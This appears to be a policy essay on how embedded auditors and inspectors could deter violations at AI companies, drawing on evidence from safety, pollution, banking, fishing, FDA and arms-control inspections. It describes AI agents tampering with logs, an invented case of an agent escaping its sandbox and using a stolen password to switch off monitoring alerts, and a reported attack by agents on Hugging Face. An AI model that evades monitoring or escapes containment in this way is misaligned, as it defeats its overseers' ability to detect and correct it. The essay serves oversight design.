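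A regulator could also take away the gain, for example by making the company withdraw the model before it has earned much. Being caught then leaves the company *F* + *G* worse off than not being caught, so *p* has to exceed *G* ÷ (*F* + *G*). This lowers the threshold from one in six to one in seven for the €600 million fine, but it is still 99% for the $1 million fine. Withdrawal without a fine is a weak deterrent, because a company that is caught is no worse off than if it had obeyed the rule.

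The model also shows when an auditor is worth adding. If an auditor raises *p* from 10% to 25%, the €600 million fine begins to deter the €100 million violation. If *p* was already 20%, the fine would deter the violation without the auditor.

Many violations don't involve a calculation like this. Engineers forget a step or don't know that a rule exists, and an auditor can help by pointing out the mistake. Someone who skips a test to get home early gains little and might lose their job, so an auditor nearby could deter them even if the company's fine is trivial. The same auditor is much less likely to deter a chief executive who wants the $100 million.

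### Workplaces and factories

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to go where something has already gone wrong. Injuries usually fall after a bad year even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate what inspections achieve.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and injury costs fell 26%. According to Levine's testimony to Congress (2012), which has the same title, the improvement seemed to last at least five years. The inspected firms were no more likely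 to close than the others.

The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the agency's draw but not selected, so they chose comparison firms by matching industry, region and size. Because this isn't quite a randomised trial, the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate.

A larger study of a federal programme used a lottery to assign inspections among 13,251 hazardous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the study, reports a 4% reduction in serious injuries for each workplace that inspectors visited, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). That figure is probably too low, because within the next three years inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery. In the published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through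 Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years.

A single inspection seems to prevent between 4% and 9% of injuries at the workplace inspected. That is worth the roughly $3,400 each inspection costs, but the figure doesn't isolate deterrence, because the inspector may have made the firm fix a machine or told the manager about a hazard nobody had noticed. Levine also told Congress that the California method can't measure how the threat of inspection affects workplaces that inspectors don't visit, which is most of what Becker's model is about.

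*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more than before, which was disappointing compared with the same researchers' earlier success in reforming how Gujarat's plants hired auditors.

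The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. Using a model of these choices, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the regulator's chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, the plants the regulator was most willing to punish. A second visit to an ordinary violator made detection more likely but did not make a penalty much more likely.

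### Banks whose supervisors left

The best evidence on continuing oversight comes from the relocation of a regional office that supervised American savings and loan associations, which mostly lent money for homes. In 1983 the office, which was responsible for Texas and four nearby states, moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had better transport. Almost all of its supervision staff quit, and only two of the eleven people who moved were supervisors.

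Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared these lenders with others elsewhere in the country that were under the same rules. The lenders that had lost their supervisors raised their risky property investments by up to 5 percentage points of total assets. More of them failed, and their failures cost the government's insurance fund more. Two years after the move, officials brought in examiners from other regions, and the extra risk-taking stopped.

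A local economic collapse could have produced a similar pattern, so the researchers also looked at commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor, and found no such change. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), also reports that the unsupervised lenders grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

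Much of what the lenders did was legal, since Congress had recently allowed them to make riskier investments. Supervisors had restrained them by visiting, judging the quality of their loans and pressing their directors to change course. AI auditors are in a similar position, because few rules bind AI developers and many of the decisions worth questioning are lawful. But an AI company can disregard an auditor's objections, because the auditor, unlike the supervisors, has no government agency behind it.

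Kandrac and Schlusche cite other studies of banks with similar results. These found more debt and a higher risk of failure at banks further from their supervisor's office, and fewer bad loans at banks that examiners visited more often. None of these studies isolates the effect of stationing a supervisor permanently inside the bank.

### Fishing boats and air monitors

Fishing regulators have put observers on boats for decades, and have had to ask whether trips with observers resemble trips without them. In New England, boats that catch cod and other bottom-dwelling fish need quota for what they land. If quota is expensive, a captain may make more money by illegally throwing some of the catch back. The regulator uses trips with an observer aboard to estimate how much fish all the boats throw back. Only 14% to 32% of trips had an observer between 2010 and 2019, according to *Review of methodologies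 for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data* (Duarte and Cadrin, 2024).

In 2019 a panel reviewed four analyses of these trips. The most convincing compared trips that the same boat made with and without an observer, within 45 days of each other. Boats kept less fish and earned less money on the observed trips (Holland, Kerr and colleagues, 2019, *Scientific and Statistical Committee Sub-Panel Peer Review Report*). Trip lengths also differed, which could explain part of this. The panel concluded that captains behave differently with an observer aboard, and that the official figures probably underestimate how much fish boats throw back on trips without one. In 2021 the fishery's managers raised the target for monitoring, by observers and cameras combined, to 100% of trips.

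The panel also noted that some captains can adjust more than others. Captains who use fixed nets have often set them before leaving the dock, while trawler captains can change their plans at short notice. Similarly, an AI company can stop a training run in minutes but would need days to move thousands of chips.

Air pollution provides a clearer test, because satellites can measure it when the official monitors are off. Many American monitors run one day in six, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared 13 years of satellite readings from monitored and unmonitored days. The air around these monitors was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days, and the gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit. On monitored days, cities were also 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to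 pollute less.

Sites that monitored every day showed no gap, and at the other sites the gap disappeared once the monitor was retired. Pollution fell on monitored days and then returned to normal, without rising above normal on the other days to compensate. The official record therefore showed cleaner air than people usually breathed. Similarly, an AI auditor who visited on a known schedule could write an accurate report about an unrepresentative week.

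### What the successes have in common

The successes and failures come from different industries and countries, so comparing them cannot prove what made the difference. Still, inspectors seem to do better when they can make the host fix what they find. Savings and loan supervisors could go to the directors. In Gujarat, extra visits changed little where an ordinary violation was unlikely to lead to a penalty.

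Deterrence also depends on whether the host knows when nobody is watching. Captains can see when no observer is aboard, and a county can look up the days when its monitors are off. In both cases good behaviour stopped when the observation did. California's inspections had a longer effect, perhaps because a firm that has put a guard on a machine has little reason to remove it. Auditors can therefore expect more lasting results from changes that are hard to reverse, such as building a required test into the software that releases a model.

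Choosing sites at random stops a host from predicting a visit, but Duflo and colleagues found that targeted visits did more good. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal programme could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. An AI inspectorate could combine targeting with unpredictability by giving riskier sites a higher chance of a visit and every site at least some chance. That would require good information about which sites are risky, which the Gujarat regulator lacked even after years of inspections.

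### How presence can mislead

Violations can move to places the auditor doesn't go. A company with auditors in its San Francisco office might run a questionable experiment in a rented data centre or a foreign subsidiary. The auditors would see conduct improve in San Francisco, even if the company as a whole had not changed. To detect the shift, they need a company-wide measure, such as total chip use.

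A company can also prepare for an announced visit by postponing a risky run, tidying the records and reminding staff of the rules. Tidy records are easier to audit, but after such preparation the auditor sees what the company can do when it tries rather than what it normally does. The remedy is to ask for records from before the company knew the date of the visit.

Outsiders may scrutinise a company less when they hear that an auditor is on site. Suppose a regulator has a 20% chance of detecting a violation, and an auditor working independently has a 10% chance. Together they have a 28% chance, because the violation goes undetected only if both miss it. If the regulator stops looking because the auditor is there, the chance falls to 10%, half what it was before the auditor arrived. Journalists, customers and company directors could make the same mistake. An auditor can reduce this risk by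 publishing a list of what it does not check.

Reported incidents are a poor measure of whether presence deters violations, because auditors change reporting as well as conduct. In the late 1980s the federal safety agency fined a few large factories millions of dollars for bad record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled, though actual injuries probably had not. For the same reason, the California researchers took their injury figures from insurance claims rather than the firms' own logs.

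Australian fishing boats show the same effect on a smaller scale. In July 2015 the regulator began requiring cameras on many boats, and analysts on shore checked about 10% of each boat's hauls against its logbook. *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) compared the next two years with the previous six. Among boats that catch tuna and similar fish on long lines, reported contacts with seabirds rose ninefold, from 0.0006 to 0.0054 per 1,000 hooks. Reports of discarded fish also rose, but reports of kept fish did not, which makes sense because officials already checked those at the dock.

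The study had no comparison group of boats without cameras, so changes at sea could explain part of the increase, but they are unlikely to explain a ninefold rise in reported seabird incidents. Similarly, an AI company that reports more incidents after admitting auditors may have become more honest, and a regulator that punishes it for the increase will give other companies a reason to keep auditors out.

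### Resident auditors or surprise visits

The money spent on one resident inspector could instead pay for many surprise visits. If a resident inspector works 240 days a year, and a visiting inspector needs a day of travel and preparation for each day on site, the cost of one resident would pay for 120 days of visits.

The better choice depends on how many sites there are. The table gives the chance that an inspector is on site at some point during a violation, first with ten sites and then with one. On any working day, the visitors have a one in twenty chance of turning up at each site if there are ten, and a one in two chance if there is only one.

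| Length of violation | Ten sites: resident at one | Ten sites: surprise visits | One site: resident | One site: surprise visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working day | 10% | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 working days | 10% | 40% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 60 working days | 10% | 95% | 100% | Almost 100% |

The 10% figure assumes that a violation is equally likely at any of the ten sites. A company that breaks the rule deliberately would choose one of the nine sites without an inspector, so the true figure for the resident inspector could be close to zero. The surprise visits would pass the one in six threshold from the earlier example at all ten sites, provided that the violation lasted at least four working days, the inspector always noticed it and a fine always followed.

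The inspectorate should use a separate random draw each day to decide which sites to visit. If it promised each site exactly twelve visits a year, a host that had received its twelfth in September would know that no more visits were coming until January.

Visitors lose much of their advantage when a violation is hard to recognise. If a visiting inspector would notice it on only one day in five, the chance of catching a ten-day violation across ten sites falls from 40% to about 10%. Any competent inspector can count chips on a first visit, but it is easier to spot that managers have quietly stopped following a release procedure if the inspector knows how they followed it last month. A company could also halt a forbidden training run while the visitor is signing in, so visitors need logs that the host can't edit.

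This suggests putting resident auditors in company headquarters, since there are few of them and violations there are subtle, and making surprise visits to the more numerous data centres, where the checks are simpler. No experiment has compared the two methods at equal cost, so this split is based on arithmetic and on assumptions that an inspectorate should replace with its own figures.

Continuous recording could improve either arrangement. The Australian analysts checked only a sample of hauls, but the footage covered far more, so captains couldn't easily tell which hauls would be checked. Auditors could keep complete logs of an AI company's internal agents and review a random 10% of the hours. A violation that touched 20 separate hours would have an 88% chance of appearing in the sample. Costs also tend to rise more slowly than coverage. Zou cites a 1993 estimate that an air monitor cost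 about $21,000 a year to run one day in six and $41,000 to run every day.

A host might respond by letting the recorder fail at convenient moments. American air monitors can miss up to 25% of their scheduled readings each quarter, and the federal regulator ignores the missing days. According to a guest on the podcast Resources Radio, the stricter federal Acid Rain Program fills each gap with the highest recent reading if too much data is missing, so a power plant gains nothing by switching off its monitor. An AI agreement could treat any missing hours in a chip's log as hours of training at full capacity, which would give operators a strong reason to keep the logs running.

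### A study inside an AI company

No published study measures whether embedded auditors deter violations at AI companies. The first team with employee-like access started only in October 2026, and too few companies have auditors to compare companies usefully. A study could instead compare teams inside one company.

Suppose a company has 40 teams that run AI agents on its internal systems, and a rule that every run must have monitoring switched on. Researchers choose 20 teams at random. For three months, embedded auditors can sit with those teams, read their messages and look at any run. The teams have to know this, because auditors can only deter people who know about them. The other 20 teams carry on as before and get auditors afterwards.

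The test has to measure violations without relying on the auditors. Software could log every run in all 40 teams, starting several months before the auditors arrive, and reviewers who don't know which teams had auditors could count the runs that broke the rule. Counting only the violations that auditors found wouldn't allow a comparison, since they would be looking in only half the teams.

If 10% of runs normally break the rule and auditors cut that to 5%, the study would need about 430 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. It would need more if runs by the same team resemble one another, as they tend to. If the similarity is mild, about 800 runs per group, with 40 from each team, would be enough. But if auditors had an effect the size of California's and cut violations from 10% to 9.1%, the study would need about 17,000 runs per group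 even without any similarity. A company with thousands of agents might produce that many runs in three months, but a study of human decisions almost certainly couldn't collect that many.

Engineers in different teams also talk to each other, and violations might move from watched teams to unwatched ones. To check for this, the researchers could group the teams into four divisions of ten, then assign auditors to eight teams in each of two divisions and two teams in each of the others. If unwatched teams in the heavily watched divisions committed more violations than unwatched teams elsewhere, violations had probably moved to them, but if they committed fewer, the threat of an audit had probably spread. Four divisions are too few for a firm answer, but a large difference would be worth knowing about.

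An easier test is to compare a company's logs from before, during and after an auditor's stay. Apollo Research is due to leave OpenAI after four months and Transluce after six weeks, and OpenAI could let outsiders make this comparison for each. The test resembles the study of savings and loans and the comparison of consecutive fishing trips. Duarte and Cadrin tested the fishing method on simulated data and found it unreliable when observers were aboard more than 60% of the time, because few unobserved trips remained for comparison. Companies should therefore start keeping the logs before auditors become permanent.

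The company would have to agree in advance to publish the result whatever it was, and not to change the rule or the logging during the study. It might still behave unusually well because it knew about the study. No design of this kind can measure whether auditors deter a company from releasing a dangerous model early for $100 million, because a company makes too few such decisions to compare. For those decisions, the best available guide to deterrence is the size of the penalty and the chance of facing it.

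## Acting on findings and on refusals of access

A company faces a penalty only if an auditor's finding reaches somebody who can impose one. The finding may first pass through managers, the board, a regulator and the public, and the company can often delay or block it. Today an embedded auditor can usually record a problem, tell the host and, under the better agreements, publish a conclusion, but none is known to have the power to make an AI company stop anything.

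### From the auditor's notes to a consequence

The auditor first needs a record that will hold up in a dispute. It should identify the system, the version and the time, and separate what the auditor saw from what they inferred. The host can interfere because the evidence is on its machines, and the notes usually are too. AI agents may also have altered the logs. METR argued in October that, as AI systems start to cover up misbehaviour, companies should treat the tools that record it as critical to security. One easy precaution is to compute a hash of each log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, and keep the hashes outside the company. The hashes reveal practically nothing about the contents.

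Telling the host is the easiest step, and sometimes it is enough. After METR criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it wrote an updated review that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR published both versions and explained the differences, so readers could see its original verdict and the company's response. It also promised another review if the revised report changed its opinion. Someone responsible for the problem may alter the evidence once the host knows about it, so the auditor should secure the record before telling the host, and set a date for a written answer.

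If managers don't act, the auditor can go to the board, provided the agreement gives them a way to reach it. This could matter a great deal at OpenAI, which agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025 that the board's safety committee could halt the release of a model. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of its directors and may request an outside review of the company's risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) pointed out that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. METR reviewed two parts of that report anyway. Auditors should ask for the right to write to named directors without going through management.

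Auditors can already talk to the government about some of their work. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack on 30 September, five weeks after METR's report on the attack came out. Telling a regulator something the company wants to keep quiet is riskier, because the contract may forbid it and the law protects auditors only in some cases. No American law now in force requires an embedded AI auditor to report an incident.

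Under section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, an accountant who audits a listed company and finds a likely illegal act must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the act materially affects the accounts and management doesn't fix it, the accountant may have to report to the full board. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC, the stock market regulator, and give the accountant a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive, the accountant must resign or send the report to the SEC within another business day, and nobody can bring a private suit over what that report says. An AI law could copy this procedure almost step for step, giving the company a brief chance to come forward itself.

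Publication doesn't depend on a regulator's interest, and Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a reader commenting on METR's Frontier Risk Report thought evaluators were still in a weak position because they needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation.

Publication is also slow. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and the investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. Their 91-page report and OpenAI's 37-page account both appeared on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That was 44 days after the attack ended, even though the investigators worked quickly. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope. METR has suggested that narrower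 initial investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, The Decoder reported. An agreement could let the auditor publish a one-page notice within days and the full report later.

### An invented containment failure

Suppose a developer runs AI agents in a sandbox, a part of its network that the agents are not supposed to leave. On 1 March an agent gets out, uses an engineer's password to log in to the monitoring system and switches off the alerts for four hours. Another engineer notices that day, changes the password and records the episode as a network fault. Nobody is hurt. On 11 March an embedded auditor compares the alert log with the fault records and works out what happened.

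The table shows how the case unfolds under a voluntary agreement like METR's with Anthropic, first on its own and then with California's duty to report added. It assumes the company is slow and defensive but doesn't throw the auditor out.

| Date | Voluntary agreement only | With California's duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | The auditor secures the logs and tells the head of security | The same, and managers can no longer say they didn't know |
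| 16 March | No deadline applies | The company's 15 days run out, if they began when the engineer noticed |
| 18 March | With no written answer, the auditor writes to the board if the agreement allows it | The auditor can also report a suspected violation to the Attorney General in confidence |
| 10 April | The auditor sends the company a draft, and it asks for redactions | The Attorney General may be investigating, and could seek a fine of up to $1 million |
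| 10 May | The auditor publishes the main finding | The auditor publishes the main finding |

Under the voluntary agreement, a responsible company would pause the agents on 11 March and might tell the public itself. If the company doesn't tell them, the public learns nothing for 60 days, and the agents may be running throughout that time. The company could also end the auditor's access on 12 March. The auditor would then have to publish using only the evidence they had secured in a day.

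The company's lawyers would probably argue that it had no duty to report this incident. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, which didn't happen here. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Using a stolen password to switch off alerts looks like deception, but it is much less clear whether four hours without alerts made a catastrophe materially more likely.

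If the lawyers are right, the company has broken no reporting rule and the auditor has only the voluntary agreement to rely on. The auditor could still use the channel that SB 53 requires the state to provide for reports from the public, but would have to leave out confidential details or risk a lawsuit. Even if the lawyers are wrong, SB 53 gives no official the power to pause the agents. A law could avoid this dispute by requiring companies to report any agent that leaves its sandbox or disables monitoring, whether or not anyone is hurt.

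### What inspectors, examiners and monitors can do

American meat inspectors have the kind of power that the auditor in this case lacks. They work for the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. eCFR's *Rules of Practice* (1999) sets out three actions:

1. A regulatory control action stops or slows a production line, rejects equipment or holds back particular meat.
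2. A withholding action refuses the official mark of inspection.
3. A suspension takes the inspectors away from all or part of the plant.

Withdrawing inspectors punishes a meat plant that needs federal inspection, because the plant can't legally sell meat without inspection and has to close. An AI company can carry on as before if its auditors walk out.

Meat inspectors can also stop a line without proving that the meat is bad, if conditions prevent them from determining that it isn't. An AI auditor with a similar power could pause a training run because its logs were missing, without having to show what they contained.

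How much warning the plant gets depends on the problem. FSIS can suspend inspection without notice if the plant has shipped contaminated meat or someone there has threatened or intimidated an inspector. For problems that develop more slowly, such as repeated lapses in the plant's safety plan, the agency gives the plant notice and three business days to respond. FSIS's *EIAO Rules of Practice*, a training presentation, says the agency can act immediately on an imminent threat but otherwise has to give details and an opportunity to correct the problem. A plant can appeal an inspector's decision to the inspector's supervisor, and the agency can put a suspension on hold while the plant operates under agreed conditions.

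The power to act on findings helps only if someone uses it. Inspectors recorded 69 violations at a Boar's Head meat plant in Virginia in the year before the US Food Safety and Inspection Service suspended it in July 2024. By then, listeria from the plant had caused an outbreak that killed ten people.

Bank examiners write up a problem as a "matter requiring attention", and the bank's directors have to make sure it is fixed. Examiners can't shut a branch on the spot, but if the bank doesn't fix the problem, their agency can fine it or order it to stop a practice. In urgent cases the order takes effect at once, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to lift it. Banks usually comply long before they receive an order, because they know the agency can escalate. Problems can pile up when the agency is slow to escalate, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. It had 31 open supervisory warnings when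 it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

Corporate monitors are closer to AI auditors in that they are usually private lawyers or consultants whom the company pays. A company generally gets one after losing a case or settling with prosecutors. The monitor can't order the company to do anything, but reports to a judge who can hold the company in contempt, or to a prosecutor who can revive the charges.

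Monitors' reports may never reach the public, however. HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012 after admitting that it had failed to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through the bank. A customer later asked to see one of the monitor's reports, and a judge ordered the release of a redacted version, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2017. An AI company could offer a similar trade, letting auditors report to the government in return for keeping their reports private. That would be a good trade only if the government had the power and the will to act on the reports.

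### Apple's fight with its monitor

In 2013 federal judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to spend two years assessing whether Apple's antitrust policies and training were adequate.

Apple complained almost immediately that Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour and wanted to interview senior executives and directors before the company had finished revising its policies. It accused him of conducting a roving investigation and asked for his removal. Bromwich complained that Apple was giving him far less access than he was used to.

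Cote refused to remove him in January 2014. The appeals court paused his work for a few weeks while it considered the matter, then let him resume. It noted that the government agreed his job was to assess the compliance programme, not to look for new antitrust violations, and that he could demand only documents and interviews relevant to that job. In May 2015 the appeals court upheld Cote's refusal to disqualify him, although it criticised him for filing a sworn statement supporting the government in the dispute. Cote ended the monitorship that October on the recommendation of the Justice Department, which said that Apple had improved its programme but had never really cooperated with the monitor.

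Apple lost on the main question, but it got a clear statement of the monitor's limits and used up much of two years. A company could do the same to an AI auditor, so the agreement or court order should settle fees, scope and the right to interview executives before the work starts. If a dispute does reach court, the auditor should give evidence about access when the court asks for it and leave the legal argument to the regulator. Because Bromwich had a court order behind him, Apple could challenge his access in court but couldn't revoke it on its own.

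### When refusing an inspection breaks the law

A host with something to hide may prefer a fine for refusing an inspection to whatever the inspection would reveal. Congress dealt with this problem for drugs in 2012 and for medical devices in 2017. If a factory delays, denies or limits an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or refuses to let inspectors in, the law treats the products made there as adulterated. The FDA doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with them, and selling an adulterated drug is illegal.

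The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing* (2024) gives examples of conduct that may count as any of these. The guidance isn't binding, but its examples would be useful to anyone drafting a rule for AI audits, because most have obvious parallels there.

| At a drug or device factory | A parallel at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Leaving the investigator in a conference room without documents or the responsible staff | Giving the auditor a desk but no working login |
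| Stopping production so that the investigator can't watch it | Pausing the AI agents while the auditor is on site |
| Removing columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over | Removing the reasoning from agents' transcripts |
| Sending staff home and claiming that the factory isn't producing anything | Moving a project's staff elsewhere for the week of the visit |

The FDA accepts reasonable explanations for delaying or limiting an inspection. A factory can make an investigator put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area, or take longer to hand over records because there are so many. It can also black out information that the FDA has no right to inspect, which includes most financial and personnel data. The FDA can check these redactions against a list in the statute, which is much better than arguing over whether something is a trade secret.

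Ignoring the FDA can also count as refusal. In 2022 Gulf States International failed to answer the agency's requests for records. The FDA told the company it had "no indication of the level of quality assurance" for its drugs, according to RAPS's *FDA issues warning letters to two firms*. RAPS's *FDA cites drug firms for CGMP violations, failing to provide records* describes a Chinese drug maker, Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical, that also left several emailed requests unanswered. In a June warning letter, *Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical Co., Ltd* (2026), the FDA said that American officials could detain the company's shipments or refuse them entry. It gave the company 15 working days to reply, and suggested that it could ask for an inspection.

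An equivalent rule for AI would make it illegal to sell access to a model whose developer had unreasonably obstructed an audit. Developers would fear this far more than a $1 million fine. Regulators might be unwilling to impose it on a model that hospitals and banks rely on, so a law could first bar the developer from releasing new models and extend the ban to existing ones only if the obstruction continued.

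### How the threat of delisting opened Chinese audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including firms in other countries. Chinese authorities kept it from properly inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly by invoking state secrets laws (DLA Piper, 2022). The stand-off lasted more than a decade, according to Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022).

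In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* (Prentice, Xie and Heavey, 2022) reported that around 200 Chinese companies, including the online retailer Alibaba, were at risk.

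The two governments agreed in August 2022 that the PCAOB could choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete work papers and interview staff. American inspectors then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong testing whether the Chinese side would keep to the agreement. On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time and withdrew its earlier findings to the contrary.

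In a statement from the PCAOB (2022), the board's chair, Erica Williams, said this access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". The PCAOB had an interest in praising a law that gave it more power, but the timing supports her claim. Access came within two years of the Act, after ten years of failed negotiation. Later that month, Congress shortened the period from three years to two.

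The first two inspection reports, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in all four audits inspected at KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and in three of the four inspected at PwC's Hong Kong firm.

The threat worked even though the listed companies weren't the ones refusing. They stood to lose access to American investors, which gave the Chinese government a strong reason to compromise. A similar law could help when a cloud company or landlord keeps an auditor out of an AI developer's data centre. If the developer couldn't release models until its auditor got in, the cloud company would risk losing a very large customer.

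However, some hosts may prefer to leave the market. In August 2022, shortly before the agreement, PetroChina and four other state-owned companies announced that they would give up their New York listings. An AI law would also need a much shorter deadline, because a developer might train and retire several models in two years.

### Whether auditors should be able to stop work

The best argument for letting auditors stop work is that they can act quickly. A report that comes out 44 days after an attack can't prevent it, and a board committee may not meet for weeks. An auditor who sees an agent switching off its own monitoring may have only minutes to intervene. The engineer in charge may also be under pressure to finish a run on time, and the auditor isn't.

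There are good reasons to give auditors only the power to report. If an auditor can stop a run, managers may treat the auditor's silence as approval. If something goes wrong later, the auditor has to investigate a decision they shared. Engineers may also tell the auditor less if one awkward remark could halt a project. A private auditor who stops a run by mistake could face a very large claim for damages.

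The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has the legal power to enter premises, take evidence and demand documents, but it can't ground an aircraft or change a rule. It makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation has 90 days to respond to those addressed to it. Because the Board doesn't regulate airlines, it can freely criticise the agency that does. A commenter on *LessWrong*'s copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted neutral investigators of AI incidents to have the same level of access, and thought the law should compel companies to give it after sufficiently severe incidents. That seems right for working out what happened. But air-crash investigators arrive after the crash and can rely on another agency to ground aircraft, while AI investigators have no equivalent agency to rely on.

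A limited power to pause would avoid most of the difficulties. The auditor could pause one run or one group of agents for no more than 72 hours, and only for reasons on a short list, such as disabled monitoring, model weights leaving the company or missing logs. The auditor would have to give written reasons immediately. The company could appeal within hours to someone both sides had named in advance, and only a regulator or the company's board could extend the pause. The agreement should protect the auditor from claims over honest mistakes and specify that a decision not to pause a run doesn't count as approval of it.

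A mistaken pause would be expensive but not ruinous. At $2 per chip per hour, stopping a training run on 100,000 chips for 72 hours would waste $14.4 million of computing time. The company would lose little of the work, because it could resume from the last saved copy of the model. If a pause were certain to prevent a $1 billion accident, it would be worth making whenever the chance of that accident without a pause was above about 1.4%. Pausing a model that customers are using could cost far more and might itself be dangerous, so that decision is better left to the board or a regulator.

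A company can try this without a new law by giving an auditor the power by contract. It could start with internal agents, where a pause wouldn't affect customers, and rehearse pausing them. The first rehearsal would probably show whether anyone on duty overnight knows how to stop the agents.

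## Placing foreign or international inspectors in data centres

If an AI company refuses to admit an auditor, its government may help the auditor get in, but no higher authority can make a state admit inspectors. Suppose a treaty limited AI training, and a Chinese inspector flew to Texas to check that an American data centre was complying. The inspector would need a visa, protection from arrest for looking at American secrets, and a law requiring the data centre's owner to let them in. Only the US government could provide these, and it would suspect the inspector of spying. It could also refuse the inspection or leave the treaty.

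States have accepted foreign or international inspectors at missile factories, nuclear plants and chemical works. The treaties governing those inspections specify in detail how much notice the host gets and what it may conceal from inspectors. A data-centre treaty could borrow some of these rules.

### Thirty inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It was the first arms control treaty between the two countries to include intrusive inspections, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In June 1988, thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to watch the gates of the Hercules plant at Magna, which had made Pershing II missiles (Lifflander, 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*). The Americans chose to watch the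 factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, which had made the Soviet SS-20 and was then closed to foreigners.

The two teams could stay for thirteen years, but the treaty gave them no right to go inside the factories. They patrolled the perimeter and weighed and measured departing vehicles. A lorry too small or too light to carry a banned missile could drive on. The factory had to declare any larger shipment, and inspectors could check what was in it. Votkinsk still made a legal missile, the SS-25, with a stage that looked much like one from the banned SS-20. The Americans could therefore X-ray the canisters and look inside eight of them a year.

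Each side sent its own citizens, and the host had 20 days to reject anyone on the list. Inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant if their escorts agreed, but only for leisure. Their homes and papers had diplomatic protection. Every month they gave the host a factual report in English and Russian, and the host could add comments.

The treaty also allowed short visits to missile bases and other sites. On most of these visits, only the host's staff could take photographs, at the inspectors' request. They used the inspectors' instant camera and made two prints, one for each side, so both had the same evidence and the host knew exactly what had left the site. An AI treaty could handle log files the same way, with the host making two identical copies while the inspector watches.

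Even this narrow arrangement led to a confrontation. In March 1990 the Soviet side sent several missiles out of Votkinsk before the Americans had X-rayed them, because the two governments hadn't agreed on how to operate the newly installed X-ray machine. The inspectors could only object and report it, and the governments then negotiated a procedure. Anyone who wants monitoring equipment in a data centre should agree with the other side on how to operate it before it arrives.

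### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects on behalf of all its members, so its inspectors don't answer to a rival government. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the agency check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The basic method is bookkeeping. The state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, inspectors measure it, and the agency reports any difference as "material unaccounted for".

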